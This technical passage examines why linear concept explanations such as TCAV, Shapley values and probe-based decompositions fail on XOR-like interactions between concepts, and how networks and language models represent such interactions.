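| All or none | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 | No |
| Odd number | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | No |

Minsky and Papert's theorem on parity also covers sums whose terms each depend on up to $k$ inputs, such as bed × sofa for $k = 2$. The same averaging gives a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$, which crosses zero at most $k$ times. Parity over $n$ concepts requires $n$ crossings, so at least one term must depend on all $n$ concepts. For three concepts, a sum with a term for every concept and every pair cannot compute parity.

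Exact counting needs only terms for single concepts and pairs. For "exactly one of $n$", the score adds 1 for each concept present and subtracts 2 for each pair present, with a cut-off of 0.5. The totals for zero, one, two and three concepts are 0, 1, 0 and −3, and lower still for more, so the score passes the cut-off only when exactly one concept is present.

### Two pairs of symptoms

XOR and exact counting both contain a condition of the form "but not both". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe a medical rule without one. Symptoms A and B together are enough for a diagnosis, and so are C and D together, but mixed pairs such as A and C are not. With a cut-off of $t$, a weighted sum would have to satisfy

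$$w_A + w_B > t, \qquad w_C + w_D > t, \qquad w_A + w_C \le t, \qquad w_B + w_D \le t.$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four weights sum to more than $2t$. Adding the last two shows that the same sum is at most $2t$, which is a contradiction.

In this rule, an extra symptom never removes a diagnosis, so no symptom's effect changes direction. A weighted sum still cannot express the rule, because it adds the same amount for A whichever other symptoms are present. Under the rule, A affects the diagnosis only if B is present and C and D are not both present.

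If a sum accepts both correct pairs, it must wrongly accept at least one of A–C and B–D, and by the same argument at least one of A–D and B–C. It can make fewer mistakes by rejecting one of the correct pairs. Weights of 1.1 for A and B and 0.9 for C and D, with a cut-off of 2.1, give the right answer for 15 of the 16 combinations. The one mistake is missing a patient who has only C and D.

Both proofs are instances of a general test that *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) states for all rules over yes/no variables. The test compares a collection of "yes" cases with an equal number of "no" cases, with repeats allowed, by counting how often each concept appears in each collection. If the counts match for every concept, the rule is not separable, because any weighted sum gives the two collections the same total. The theorem also includes the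 converse, that every rule that is not separable has such a match. For XOR, the "yes" cases "A only" and "B only" match the "no" cases "neither" and "both". For the diagnosis, the "yes" cases A–B and C–D match the "no" cases A–C and B–D.

Lozin and colleagues give a test that needs no arithmetic. It applies to rules that can be written with each concept appearing only once. Such a rule is separable exactly when it can be built by adding one concept at a time, negated if necessary, with "and" or "or". For example, "A or (B and (C or D))" can be built this way, and weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, with a cut-off of 2.5, reproduce it.

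Every rule of this kind that fails contains one of two patterns, possibly with some concepts negated, once some of its concepts have fixed values. One is the diagnosis rule, "(A and B) or (C and D)". The other is "(A or B) and (C or D)", which asks for one concept from each of two groups, such as "a bed or a sofa, and a lamp or a window". Both patterns are ordinary, so a linear explanation can miss other realistic rules besides XOR.

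### How many rules are separable

With $n$ yes/no concepts there are $2^n$ combinations and $2^{2^n}$ possible rules, including rules that ignore some concepts or always give the same answer. OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, covers the number that are linearly separable:

| Concepts | Possible rules | Linearly separable | Share |
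|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

For two concepts, XOR and its opposite, "both or neither", are the only tables of answers that are not linearly separable. The separable share falls quickly as concepts are added, but it does not measure how often linear explanations work in practice. It gives every possible table equal weight, and most tables over four or five concepts have no pattern that a person would call a rule. AND, OR and "at least $m$ of $n$" are separable for any number of concepts.

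### What common tools report on XOR

A tool that assigns each concept a single number will still return numbers when the rule is XOR. To see what they look like, suppose a model computes

$$f = a + b - 2ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now the scores of A and B. At scores of 0 and 1 this equals XOR. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common.

Least-squares regression gives both A and B a weight of zero, as in the surrogate from the previous section, because half of the images with A and half of the images without it get a "yes", and the same is true of B. The fitted constant is 1/2, so the regression predicts 0.5 for every image.

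*Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) uses the same example and notes that the output is statistically independent of each feature taken alone. Any other method that examines one concept at a time, such as correlation, therefore also finds no relationship. The paper also reports that the importance score from XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, gives all the weight to one feature and none to the other, although the two matter equally.

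For XOR, the slope towards A is $1 - 2b$, which is +1 in images with only A and −1 in images with only B. The "yes" class is half one kind and half the other, so A's TCAV score, the share of "yes" images with a positive slope, is 0.5. By symmetry, so is B's.

The significance test of Kim and colleagues would therefore discard both concepts. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) interprets scores near 0.5 as neutral influence. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets them as "no consistent effect", which is more accurate here because each step changes the output strongly but in opposite directions.

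The same calculation for AND, written as $ab$, and OR, written as $a + b - ab$, shows how little the score reveals about the rule:

| Rule | Slope towards A | Slopes in the "yes" cases | TCAV score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $b$ | 1 (both) | 1 |
| OR | $1 - b$ | 1 (A only), 0 (B only), 0 (both) | 1/3 |
| XOR | $1 - 2b$ | 1 (A only), −1 (B only) | 1/2 |

OR scores lower than XOR, and a reader could take OR's score of 1/3 as a sign that A counts against the class, although under OR it never does. The score is low because TCAV treats a slope of zero like a negative slope, a flaw that Schnoor and colleagues identify. Instead of counting each image as 0 or 1, they give it a value that rises smoothly with the slope and equals 1/2 when the slope is zero. With a steep curve, the score for OR rises to about 2/3. The score for XOR stays at exactly 1/2, because the values for slopes of +1 and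 −1 always add up to one.

The scores also depend on the balance between the two kinds of "yes" image. If 80% of them contain only A, then A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, so B seems to count against the class even though the rule has not changed. Plotting the individual slopes instead of the score would help distinguish A and B, whose slopes are all +1 or −1, from an irrelevant concept, whose slopes are near zero.

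**Shapley values.** These average a concept's contribution over the possible orders of adding the concepts to a reference input. Take an image with both concepts and a reference with neither. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value of A is therefore

$$\tfrac12[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac12[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0,$$

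and B's value is also zero. Yet removing either concept from this image would change the answer.

The zeros depend on the reference. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains for the product of two features, attributions with different references answer different questions, and each can be correct for its own. For the image with both concepts, three choices give three explanations:

| Reference | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
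|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | −1 |
| Average over the four combinations | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The last row does show that both concepts matter. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the choice of reference strongly affects the result and that a neutral reference may not exist. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) find that the many versions of the Shapley value in use give very different results. So an explanation that reports zero without stating its reference is incomplete.

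The problem extends beyond XOR. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions, a feature that is relevant to the prediction has a Shapley value of zero, and that for others, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero value.

*Explaining the data or explaining a model?* uses Shapley values to divide up a different quantity, a measure of how strongly the output depends on a set of features. Under XOR, each feature alone scores 0, but the pair determines the output completely. If complete dependence scores 1, each feature's Shapley value is 1/2. These values correctly identify both features as important, but equal values don't identify the rule, because AND and OR also treat their two features symmetrically.

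### Rare combinations can hide the failure

The zero weights from regression depend on each concept appearing in half of the images, and many concepts are much rarer. If A and B each appear independently in 10% of images, 81% of images contain neither, 18% contain exactly one and 1% contain both. OR differs from XOR only when both are present, so a linear rule for OR predicts XOR with 99% accuracy.

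Regression now finds this rule. If each concept appears with probability $p$, the least-squares weight of each is $1 - 2p$ and the constant is $2p^2$:

| Frequency of each concept | Images with both | Weight of each concept | Accuracy of OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 75% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.4 | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 99% |

At 10%, the regression predicts 0.02 for images with neither concept, 0.82 for images with one and 1.62 for images with both, where the correct value is 0. A reader who saw the two large positive weights and high accuracy would have little reason to suspect XOR.

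This error follows from the other three cases. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, studies the smallest number of labelled cases that identifies a separable rule among all separable rules. For OR that number is three: "no" for neither concept and "yes" for each concept alone. These conditions are $b \le 0$, $w_A + b > 0$ and $w_B + b > 0$. Together they imply

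$$w_A + w_B + b > -b \ge 0,$$

so the answer for both concepts must be "yes". A linear model that handles the common 99% of images perfectly is therefore wrong on every image in the remaining 1%.

The problem grows with the number of concepts. Anthony shows that, on average, at most $2n$ cases are enough to determine a separable rule over $n$ concepts. With ten concepts, that is an average of at most 20 of the 1,024 combinations, and the assumption of linearity determines the answers for the rest.

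A rule with high overall accuracy can also have a high error rate within the class of interest. Suppose each of the four symptoms in the diagnosis example appears independently in 10% of patients. About 2% of patients should then get the diagnosis. The linear rule with weights of 1.1 and 0.9 fails only for patients with C and D but neither A nor B, who are 0.81% of all patients. It is more than 99% accurate, but it misses about 41% of the patients who should get the diagnosis.

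These figures assume that beds and sofas appear independently. If they tend to appear together, images with both are more common and the error is easier to find. If they never appear together, XOR and OR give the same answers on all the available images, so no test on those images can distinguish them. To tell which rule a classifier follows, an analyst needs enough images with both concepts, and a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten in the example above.

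### Exclusive-or in classifiers built from probabilities

The same limit affects classifiers that do not look like weighted sums. A generative classifier estimates how probable each combination of features is within each class, and then chooses the class that makes the observed combination more probable, allowing for how common each class is. The simplest version, naive Bayes, assumes that the features are independent within each class. Its log-odds are therefore a sum:

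$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{no} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{yes})}{P(x_i \mid \text{no})}.$$

For yes/no concepts this is a weighted sum plus a constant, so naive Bayes cannot represent XOR.

Naive Bayes assumes that A and B are independent within each class, and XOR violates this assumption as strongly as possible. If the four combinations are equally common, A and B are independent across all images. But within the "yes" class, B is absent whenever A is present, and within the "no" class, B is present whenever A is.

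More flexible models allow some features to depend on each other. Varando, Bielza and colleagues (2018), in *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers*, represent these dependencies as a graph. Two features without a direct link are independent once the class and all other features are known. A classifier contains an XOR among a set of features if, for some fixed values of the other features, changing any one feature in the set always reverses the answer. Varando and colleagues prove that this is possible only if every two features in the set have a direct link.

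The proof uses the interaction contrast. If A and B have no direct link, the contrast of the log-odds is zero for any fixed values of the other features, so

$$f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1).$$

XOR would need a positive total on the right and a negative one on the left, and its opposite would need the reverse.

Varando and colleagues give the example of a classifier with four yes/no features linked in a ring. It can represent the XOR of two neighbouring features, but not of two on opposite sides. The researchers calculate that it can represent at most 45,638 of the 65,536 possible rules, or about 70%. Without any links the number is 1,882, the same as for weighted sums of four concepts.

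A link between two concepts makes an XOR of them possible but doesn't guarantee one, and parity over three concepts is possible only if every pair is linked. The theorem also applies to Bayesian networks, which use arrows to show which features directly influence others. There, two features also count as linked if both have arrows to the same third feature. For example, if "bed" and "sofa" both have arrows to "cushion", the classifier can contain an XOR of bed and sofa even without an arrow between them.

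## How interacting concepts are represented inside a network

A network can follow the rule "exactly one of bed and sofa" even if its last layer only computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, because earlier layers can compute "exactly one" and store it in a separate entry. The rule is then linear in the activation but not in the two concepts.

### A new direction for "exactly one"

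Suppose the last hidden layer has three entries, $(a, b, x)$. The entry $a$ is 1 if the room has a bed and 0 otherwise, and $b$ does the same for a sofa. An earlier layer computes the third entry as

$$x = a + b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU term equals 1 only when both concepts are present, so $x$ is their XOR. With class weights of (0, 0, 2) and a constant of −1, the network gets every case right:

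| Bed | Sofa | Activation | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | No |

These four activations are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any set of its corners from the rest. In this space, a weighted sum with a cut-off can therefore reproduce all 16 rules over two concepts, instead of 14.

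Interpretable Basis Decomposition approximates the class weights with a weighted sum of concept directions. The direction for "bed" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "sofa" is (0, 1, 0), so every weighted sum of them has a third entry of 0. The fit gives both concepts a coefficient of zero and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2), which supplies all the positive evidence. A larger dictionary helps only if it includes a concept whose direction has a nonzero third entry, such as "exactly one of bed and sofa".

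Another network can represent the concepts differently and still produce the same logits. Suppose its third entry is the ReLU term, which is 1 when both concepts are present, and its class weights are (2, 2, −4). The decomposition gives "bed" and "sofa" coefficients of 2 each and a residual of (0, 0, −4). In a room with both, the two concepts contribute 4 and the residual subtracts 4. This explanation makes the bed and the sofa look like strong evidence for the class, whereas the first network's explanation makes them look irrelevant, even though the logits are always the same.

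In both networks, the residual's contribution has an interaction contrast of −4 over the four kinds of room, the same as the logit's. The concept terms cancel in this contrast, as they do in any weighted sum, so the residual contains the entire interaction. A concept missing from the dictionary also enlarges the residual, but if it is unrelated to beds and sofas, it adds the same average amount in all four kinds of room and leaves the contrast unchanged. Comparing residuals across the four kinds of room can therefore help to distinguish an interaction from a missing concept.

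A network can compute XOR using neurons that respond to the sum and difference of two concepts, without a neuron for either concept alone. If the concepts $a$ and $b$ are each coded as −1 or +1, $|a - b| - |a + b|$ equals 2 when they differ and −2 when they agree. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) divides each neuron's weights into a part that helps with XOR, a part that works against it, a part for a misleading third feature and a remainder. In an ideal solution, only the helpful part is left. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, prioritizes the misleading feature. A classifier trained on an XOR class may therefore rely on a simpler cue that happens to occur with that class.

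### Concepts that have no direction

In the example above, each concept has a direction, but their effects do not add. Effects can add even when one of the concepts has no direction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) illustrate in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network can separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras perfectly without giving "striped" a direction. Suppose its activations place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no line separates the two striped animals from the other two. Training used no labels for stripes, so it did not favor putting the striped animals on the same side of a line.

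Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear probe with a kernel classifier, which judges an activation by the examples near it. A kernel $\kappa(h, h')$ is a number that grows as two activations get closer. The concept density at $h$ is the average kernel value to the examples with the concept, minus the average to those without it:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \kappa(h, h_n^{-}).$$

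With one example of each animal and the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance, the density is about +0.37 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.37 at the lion and the cow. The concept activation region is the part of activation space classified as having the concept, and it can have several separate pieces. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary because it needs only some of the examples.

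Crabbé and van der Schaar compared linear and kernel classifiers on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in deeper layers, which have fewer dimensions and so make a flat boundary harder to find. A linear probe is sometimes enough. In a separate study of prostate cancer, they used a linear kernel to detect five clinical grades in a network's activations, with 90% to 100% accuracy.

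A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so TCAV's derivative is not available. The replacement, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's images whose activations lie in the concept's region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of images that really show the concept, according to human labels:

| Dataset | Correlation of TCAR | Correlation of TCAV |
|---|---|---|
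| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The design of the comparison favours TCAR, since TCAR estimates exactly this share. TCAV measures how the class score responds to a concept, and a network may ignore a concept even when it is present in every image of a class. The table is good evidence that the regions detect concepts accurately, but not that the network uses them.

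Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the derivative and allow the concept to be non-linear. They copy the network and fine-tune the copy to predict the concept, which gives a function $g$ alongside the original class score $f$. If both depended on a single number $x$, the chain rule would give the effect of the concept on the class as $f'(x)/g'(x)$. For an activation with many entries, the version for one concept is

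$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}.$$

When $g$ is linear, its gradient is the concept direction, and the formula reduces to TCAV's derivative apart from a scaling factor.

The first test of Concept Gradient used an artificial problem with two inputs. The concepts were sines of the inputs, and the target was a weighted sum of the concepts, so the correct importance of each concept was its weight. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and 0.035 for the best concept activation vector. Both sines only rise over the range of inputs used, so a flat boundary could separate high from low values of either concept. The concept activation vector was still less accurate because its direction is constant, while the slope of a sine changes. The target was additive, so the experiment did not test interactions between concepts.

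For photographs of birds, they ranked 112 attributes by importance and measured what share of the attributes present in an image were in the top 30. With the network Inception v3, the share was 98% for Concept Gradient and 73% for TCAV. Again, this measures whether a method finds the concepts that are present, not whether it finds those that affected the decision. In the last layer, where the two methods are equivalent, TCAV had its best result and Concept Gradient its worst.

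Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also choose a layer, freeze everything before it, and fine-tune a copy of the layers above it to detect the concept. They argue that if layers with this structure cannot detect the concept, the original layers could not have used it either. If the fine-tuned copy succeeds, that proves only that these layers could detect the concept, not that the original ones do, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

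The concept may also have disappeared before the chosen layer. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili examined the probes for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" that Zhou and colleagues had trained on the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. All three responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse racing track, and some images ranked at the top for more than one animal. The network had apparently merged the species into a general "animal" concept, because telling them apart did not matter for recognising places. The decomposition still used these probes and ranked "elephant" as the fifth most important concept for the class "raft".

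### The caption experiments

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili measure how a concept relates to a class by comparing, for each image, the network's probability for the class with the retrained copy's probability for the concept. If the concept is necessary for the class, no image should have a high class probability and a low concept probability. Their score counts these counterexamples at every cut-off. It is 1 if there are none and about 0.5 if class and concept are unrelated. They calculate similar scores for "sufficient", for "negative necessary" (the class requires the concept's absence) and for "negative sufficient" (the concept's absence is enough for the class).

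To test these scores, they wrote the word "dog" on every photograph of a dog and "cat" on every photograph of a cat, at random sizes and angles. They then trained AlexNet, an early image network, on these photographs. By design, the absence of the word "cat" was both necessary and sufficient for the class "dog". At the third layer, the retrained copy gave scores of 78% for "negative necessary" and 89% for "negative sufficient". When a linear probe replaced the retrained copy, all four scores were similar and did not reveal the relation, because a flat boundary could not extract this information even though the layer contained it.

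Directional derivatives were tested at the fifth layer on all four combinations of animal and caption. A "cat" caption had never appeared on a dog photograph in training, so a step towards "cat caption" should lower the score for "dog", but the derivative was positive for every photograph. Replacing the linear probe with the non-linear concept classifier gave similar results, even though that classifier's "negative necessary" score was 96%. The detector was therefore not at fault. The derivative had the opposite sign to the relation between the full predictions.

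### Why better detectors are not enough

Now suppose that every concept detector is perfect. The following table shows the three non-linear methods' results for "bed" when the class follows AND, OR or XOR of "bed" and "sofa", and all four kinds of room are equally common. The last column is for a class that contains half of the rooms with a bed and half of the rooms without one.

| Measure for "bed" | AND | OR | XOR | Bed irrelevant |
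|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAR score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average Concept Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Necessary" score | 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Sufficient" score | 0.57 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Concept Gradient row uses the smooth formulas for the three rules, such as $a + b - 2ab$ for XOR. The last two columns are identical, so none of these measures can distinguish a concept in an XOR rule from an irrelevant one. As with TCAV, the individual gradients would differ between the two cases, but averaging removes the difference.

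A linear head cannot compute the XOR of two concepts even when the concept scores are perfect, so detecting concepts and combining them need separate fixes. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili address both by feeding the outputs of their concept classifiers into a decision tree.

A non-linear detector can capture an XOR only if an analyst already suspects the combination and defines it as a concept. In another experiment, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili gave each class of handwritten digits two colours from opposite sides of the colour space, such as a blue and a red for the digit 1, and treated "blue or red" as one concept. No flat boundary in the colour space separates one such pair from another, but the retrained copy detected the concept, and its "necessary" score for the digit 1 was 0.86.

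### Exclusive-or directions in a language model

The three-entry example shows that a network can give XOR its own direction when the task requires it. In January 2024, Sam Marks tested whether language models also do this when the XOR has no apparent use. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that they might, and Marks ran the experiments to try to prove him wrong.

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, and about 3,000 short statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Each statement had three yes/no features: whether it began with "Alice", contained "not", and was true. Marks trained linear probes on the model's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing.

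The model has no obvious reason to compute "begins with Alice XOR contains not", and the directions for the two features are not enough for an accurate probe for it. A probe can reach 75% accuracy without any XOR direction by computing OR, which matches XOR in three of the four combinations, but Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect. They remained accurate after Marks grouped the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation, which made "not" itself unreadable. The result also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

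Shuffling the model's weights removed the effect. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%. So the XOR direction was not simply a result of passing the words through a large random network.

Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Another researcher, using a different model, combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, which is no evidence of an XOR direction. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the XOR probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. In small random networks, a probe could read XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

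One explanation researchers proposed is that the XOR direction is a side effect. If a model computes feature A slightly differently when B is present, a probe can use the difference to read the XOR of A and B. Marks thought the most likely explanation was a version of this, in which a probe adds up many weak signals from features the model computes for other purposes.

The other explanation is that XORs are useful. For example, "true XOR contains not" is the truth value of a statement with its "not" removed, which a model could well need. A model might also compute many combinations early on because it has not yet computed which ones will matter. Shah expected both explanations to be partly right.

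### Exclusive-or as a by-product of AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found a mechanism for the side effect in a small network. The network receives 100 yes/no inputs, three of them active at a time, and must output the AND of every pair. There are 4,950 pairs but only 1,000 neurons, so the network cannot give each pair its own neuron. After training, each neuron was connected to every input with either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, and the two kinds of weight followed no discernible pattern.

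For any two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, the neurons then fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a constant of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | A: both positive | B1: only $v_1$ positive | B2: only $v_2$ positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
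| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum $4(A + C - B1 - B2)$ equals 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, which is AND. Because the four columns are linearly independent, other weights on the same neurons give any other rule. For XOR they are

$$\tfrac{20}{3}B1 + \tfrac{20}{3}B2 - \tfrac{40}{3}C.$$

The network was trained only on AND, yet a linear probe can read XOR from it. The other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern appeared.

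The same arithmetic may explain why probes usually find the simpler feature. Reading $v_1$ alone requires weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, whose squares sum to about 46, compared with about 267 for XOR. Most training procedures penalise large weights, so a probe that could use either direction will tend to use the simpler one. Newgas notes that this preference can reverse when the penalty is on absolute values instead of squares.

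With ten or more active inputs, the network tended toward cruder solutions than this mechanism, such as approximating AND by the weighted sum $0.4(v_i + v_j)$. The mechanism's error also grows quickly for rules over three or more inputs.

A theorem by the mathematician Jürgen Forster implies that if $n$ features can occur in every combination, an activation needs roughly $2^{n/2}$ entries or more to make all their XORs linearly readable, including those of three or more features. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries per activation, which is too few for 25 features. Marks's result for pairs therefore cannot extend to arbitrary combinations of many features.

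A network can also make combinations of concepts readable by multiplying vectors. In a tensor product representation, it multiplies a vector for an item, such as "dog", by a vector for its role, such as "subject", so that each pairing gets its own direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) constructs linear probes from such products and uses them to explain trained probes that read the subject, verb and object of a sentence. If two features $a$ and $b$ are each coded as −1 or +1, the tensor product of $(1, a)$ and $(1, b)$ has the entries 1, $a$, $b$ and $ab$. The entry $ab$ is −1 exactly when the features differ, so it encodes their XOR.

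In Newgas's network, XORs are readable without being useful, which makes Marks's result less surprising. But Newgas did not test a language model, so it is still uncertain which explanation holds for LLaMA-2-13B, or whether that model ever uses these directions. It is also unclear why so much is linearly readable in general. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that successful probes do not explain why linear readability arises in deep non-linear models, and proposes a theory based on the models' architecture.

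### Probes trained while another concept is constant

If XOR directions are common, they create a problem for any probe whose training data hold another feature fixed. Suppose an analyst trains a probe for A on data where B is always absent. "A" and "A XOR B" have the same value in every training example, so the data do not determine which one the probe learns, even though the two always differ when B is present.

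A standard probe uses both directions. If the activation varies by ±1 along the direction for A and by ±$s$ along a perpendicular direction for XOR, the probe's weights are proportional to 1 and $s$. The size of its total is $1 + s^2$ when B is absent and $1 - s^2$ when B is present, because the XOR part then pushes the total toward the wrong answer. If $s = 1$, the total is zero whenever B is present, and the probe can only guess. If $s = 0.5$, the total falls from 1.25 to 0.75, so the answers remain correct but are more vulnerable to noise.

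In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" varied much less than either feature alone, which corresponds to a small $s$. This fits Marks's observation that a probe for truth trained only on statements by Alice worked well on statements by Bob. A probe trained only on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. The XOR of truth and "not" has a natural meaning, so the model may represent it more strongly.

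The same problem affects concept explanations. Return to the three-entry network with class weights (0, 0, 2), and suppose the training images for "bed" never show a sofa and those for "sofa" never show a bed. The probe for "bed" only has to separate (1, 0, 1) from (0, 0, 0), so its direction is (1, 0, 1). By the same reasoning, the direction for "sofa" is (0, 1, 1). Interpretable Basis Decomposition now gives each concept a coefficient of 2/3, with a residual of (−2/3, −2/3, 2/3):

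| Room | From "bed" | From "sofa" | Residual | Constant | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bed only | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sofa only | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.33 | −1 | −1 |

Both coefficients were zero with unbiased directions, but now the two concepts appear to explain three of the four rooms completely, and the interaction shows up in the residual only in rooms with both. The explanation also assigns 0.67 to a bed in a room with only a sofa. Training each probe on images with and without the other concept prevents both errors here, but an analyst cannot do this for every feature a network might represent.

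### Features with more than one dimension

Some language model features need more than one direction even before they interact with anything else. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can form a reducible feature because they may vary independently. A dog's breed can also form one if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. The tetrahedron of beds and sofas is also reducible, because its four corners are combinations that never occur together.

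Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, though polynomial versions also add products. The researchers grouped vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the part of the activation that each group reconstructed. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

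A linear probe can pick out Monday, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. But seven separate probes would not capture the order of the days, which the model uses. Experiments that altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that these models use the circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

This task is a larger relative of XOR. Counting days is addition modulo 7, where the total starts again from zero after six, and XOR is addition modulo 2. On a circle, the numbers become angles, and adding two angles requires products of their coordinates:

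$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For modulo 2, the only angles are 0° and 180°, so the sines are zero and the formula reduces to the product $ab$ of two features coded as ±1. In both cases the answer depends on an interaction between the two inputs.

Engels and colleagues still call their features linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space. They reject only the claim that every feature is a single line. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that truthfulness and a model's tendency to refuse requests each have several dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes small models in which the category depends on an activation's length along an axis as well as its direction. It concludes that language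 models almost certainly do not represent all features as separate linear directions, although directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

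## Explanations built from logical rules and decision trees

A logical rule over concepts can express XOR, which a weighted sum cannot. For a classifier that accepts rooms with exactly one of a bed and a sofa, the rule is "(bed and not sofa) or (sofa and not bed)". This rule is in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs in which each AND lists concepts that must be present or absent. Any rule over yes/no concepts can be written this way by making an AND for each combination of concepts that gives the answer "yes" and joining the ANDs with "or".

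A decision tree expresses the same rule as a series of tests:

```
Bed?
├─ yes: Sofa?
│       ├─ yes: reject
│       └─ no:  accept
└─ no:  Sofa?
        ├─ yes: accept
        └─ no:  reject
```

Each path from the top of the tree to an "accept" leaf is one of the ANDs. The tree tests for a sofa twice, with opposite results, so the effect of a sofa can depend on whether there is a bed.

Rules are not always shorter than sums, as these examples over yes/no concepts show:

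| Rule | Weighted sum with a cut-off | Shortest OR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | Five equal weights | 10 ANDs of 3 concepts |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | Impossible | 2 ANDs of 2 concepts |
| Exactly one of five | Impossible | 5 ANDs of 5 concepts |
| Odd number of five | Impossible | 16 ANDs of 5 concepts |

Parity is the worst case for a rule written as an OR of ANDs. If an AND left out a concept, changing that concept would reverse the correct answer but leave the AND true. Each AND must therefore include all $n$ concepts, so it covers only one combination. The rule needs $2^{n-1}$ ANDs, which is 512 for ten concepts and 524,288 for twenty. A decision tree for parity has $2^n$ leaves.

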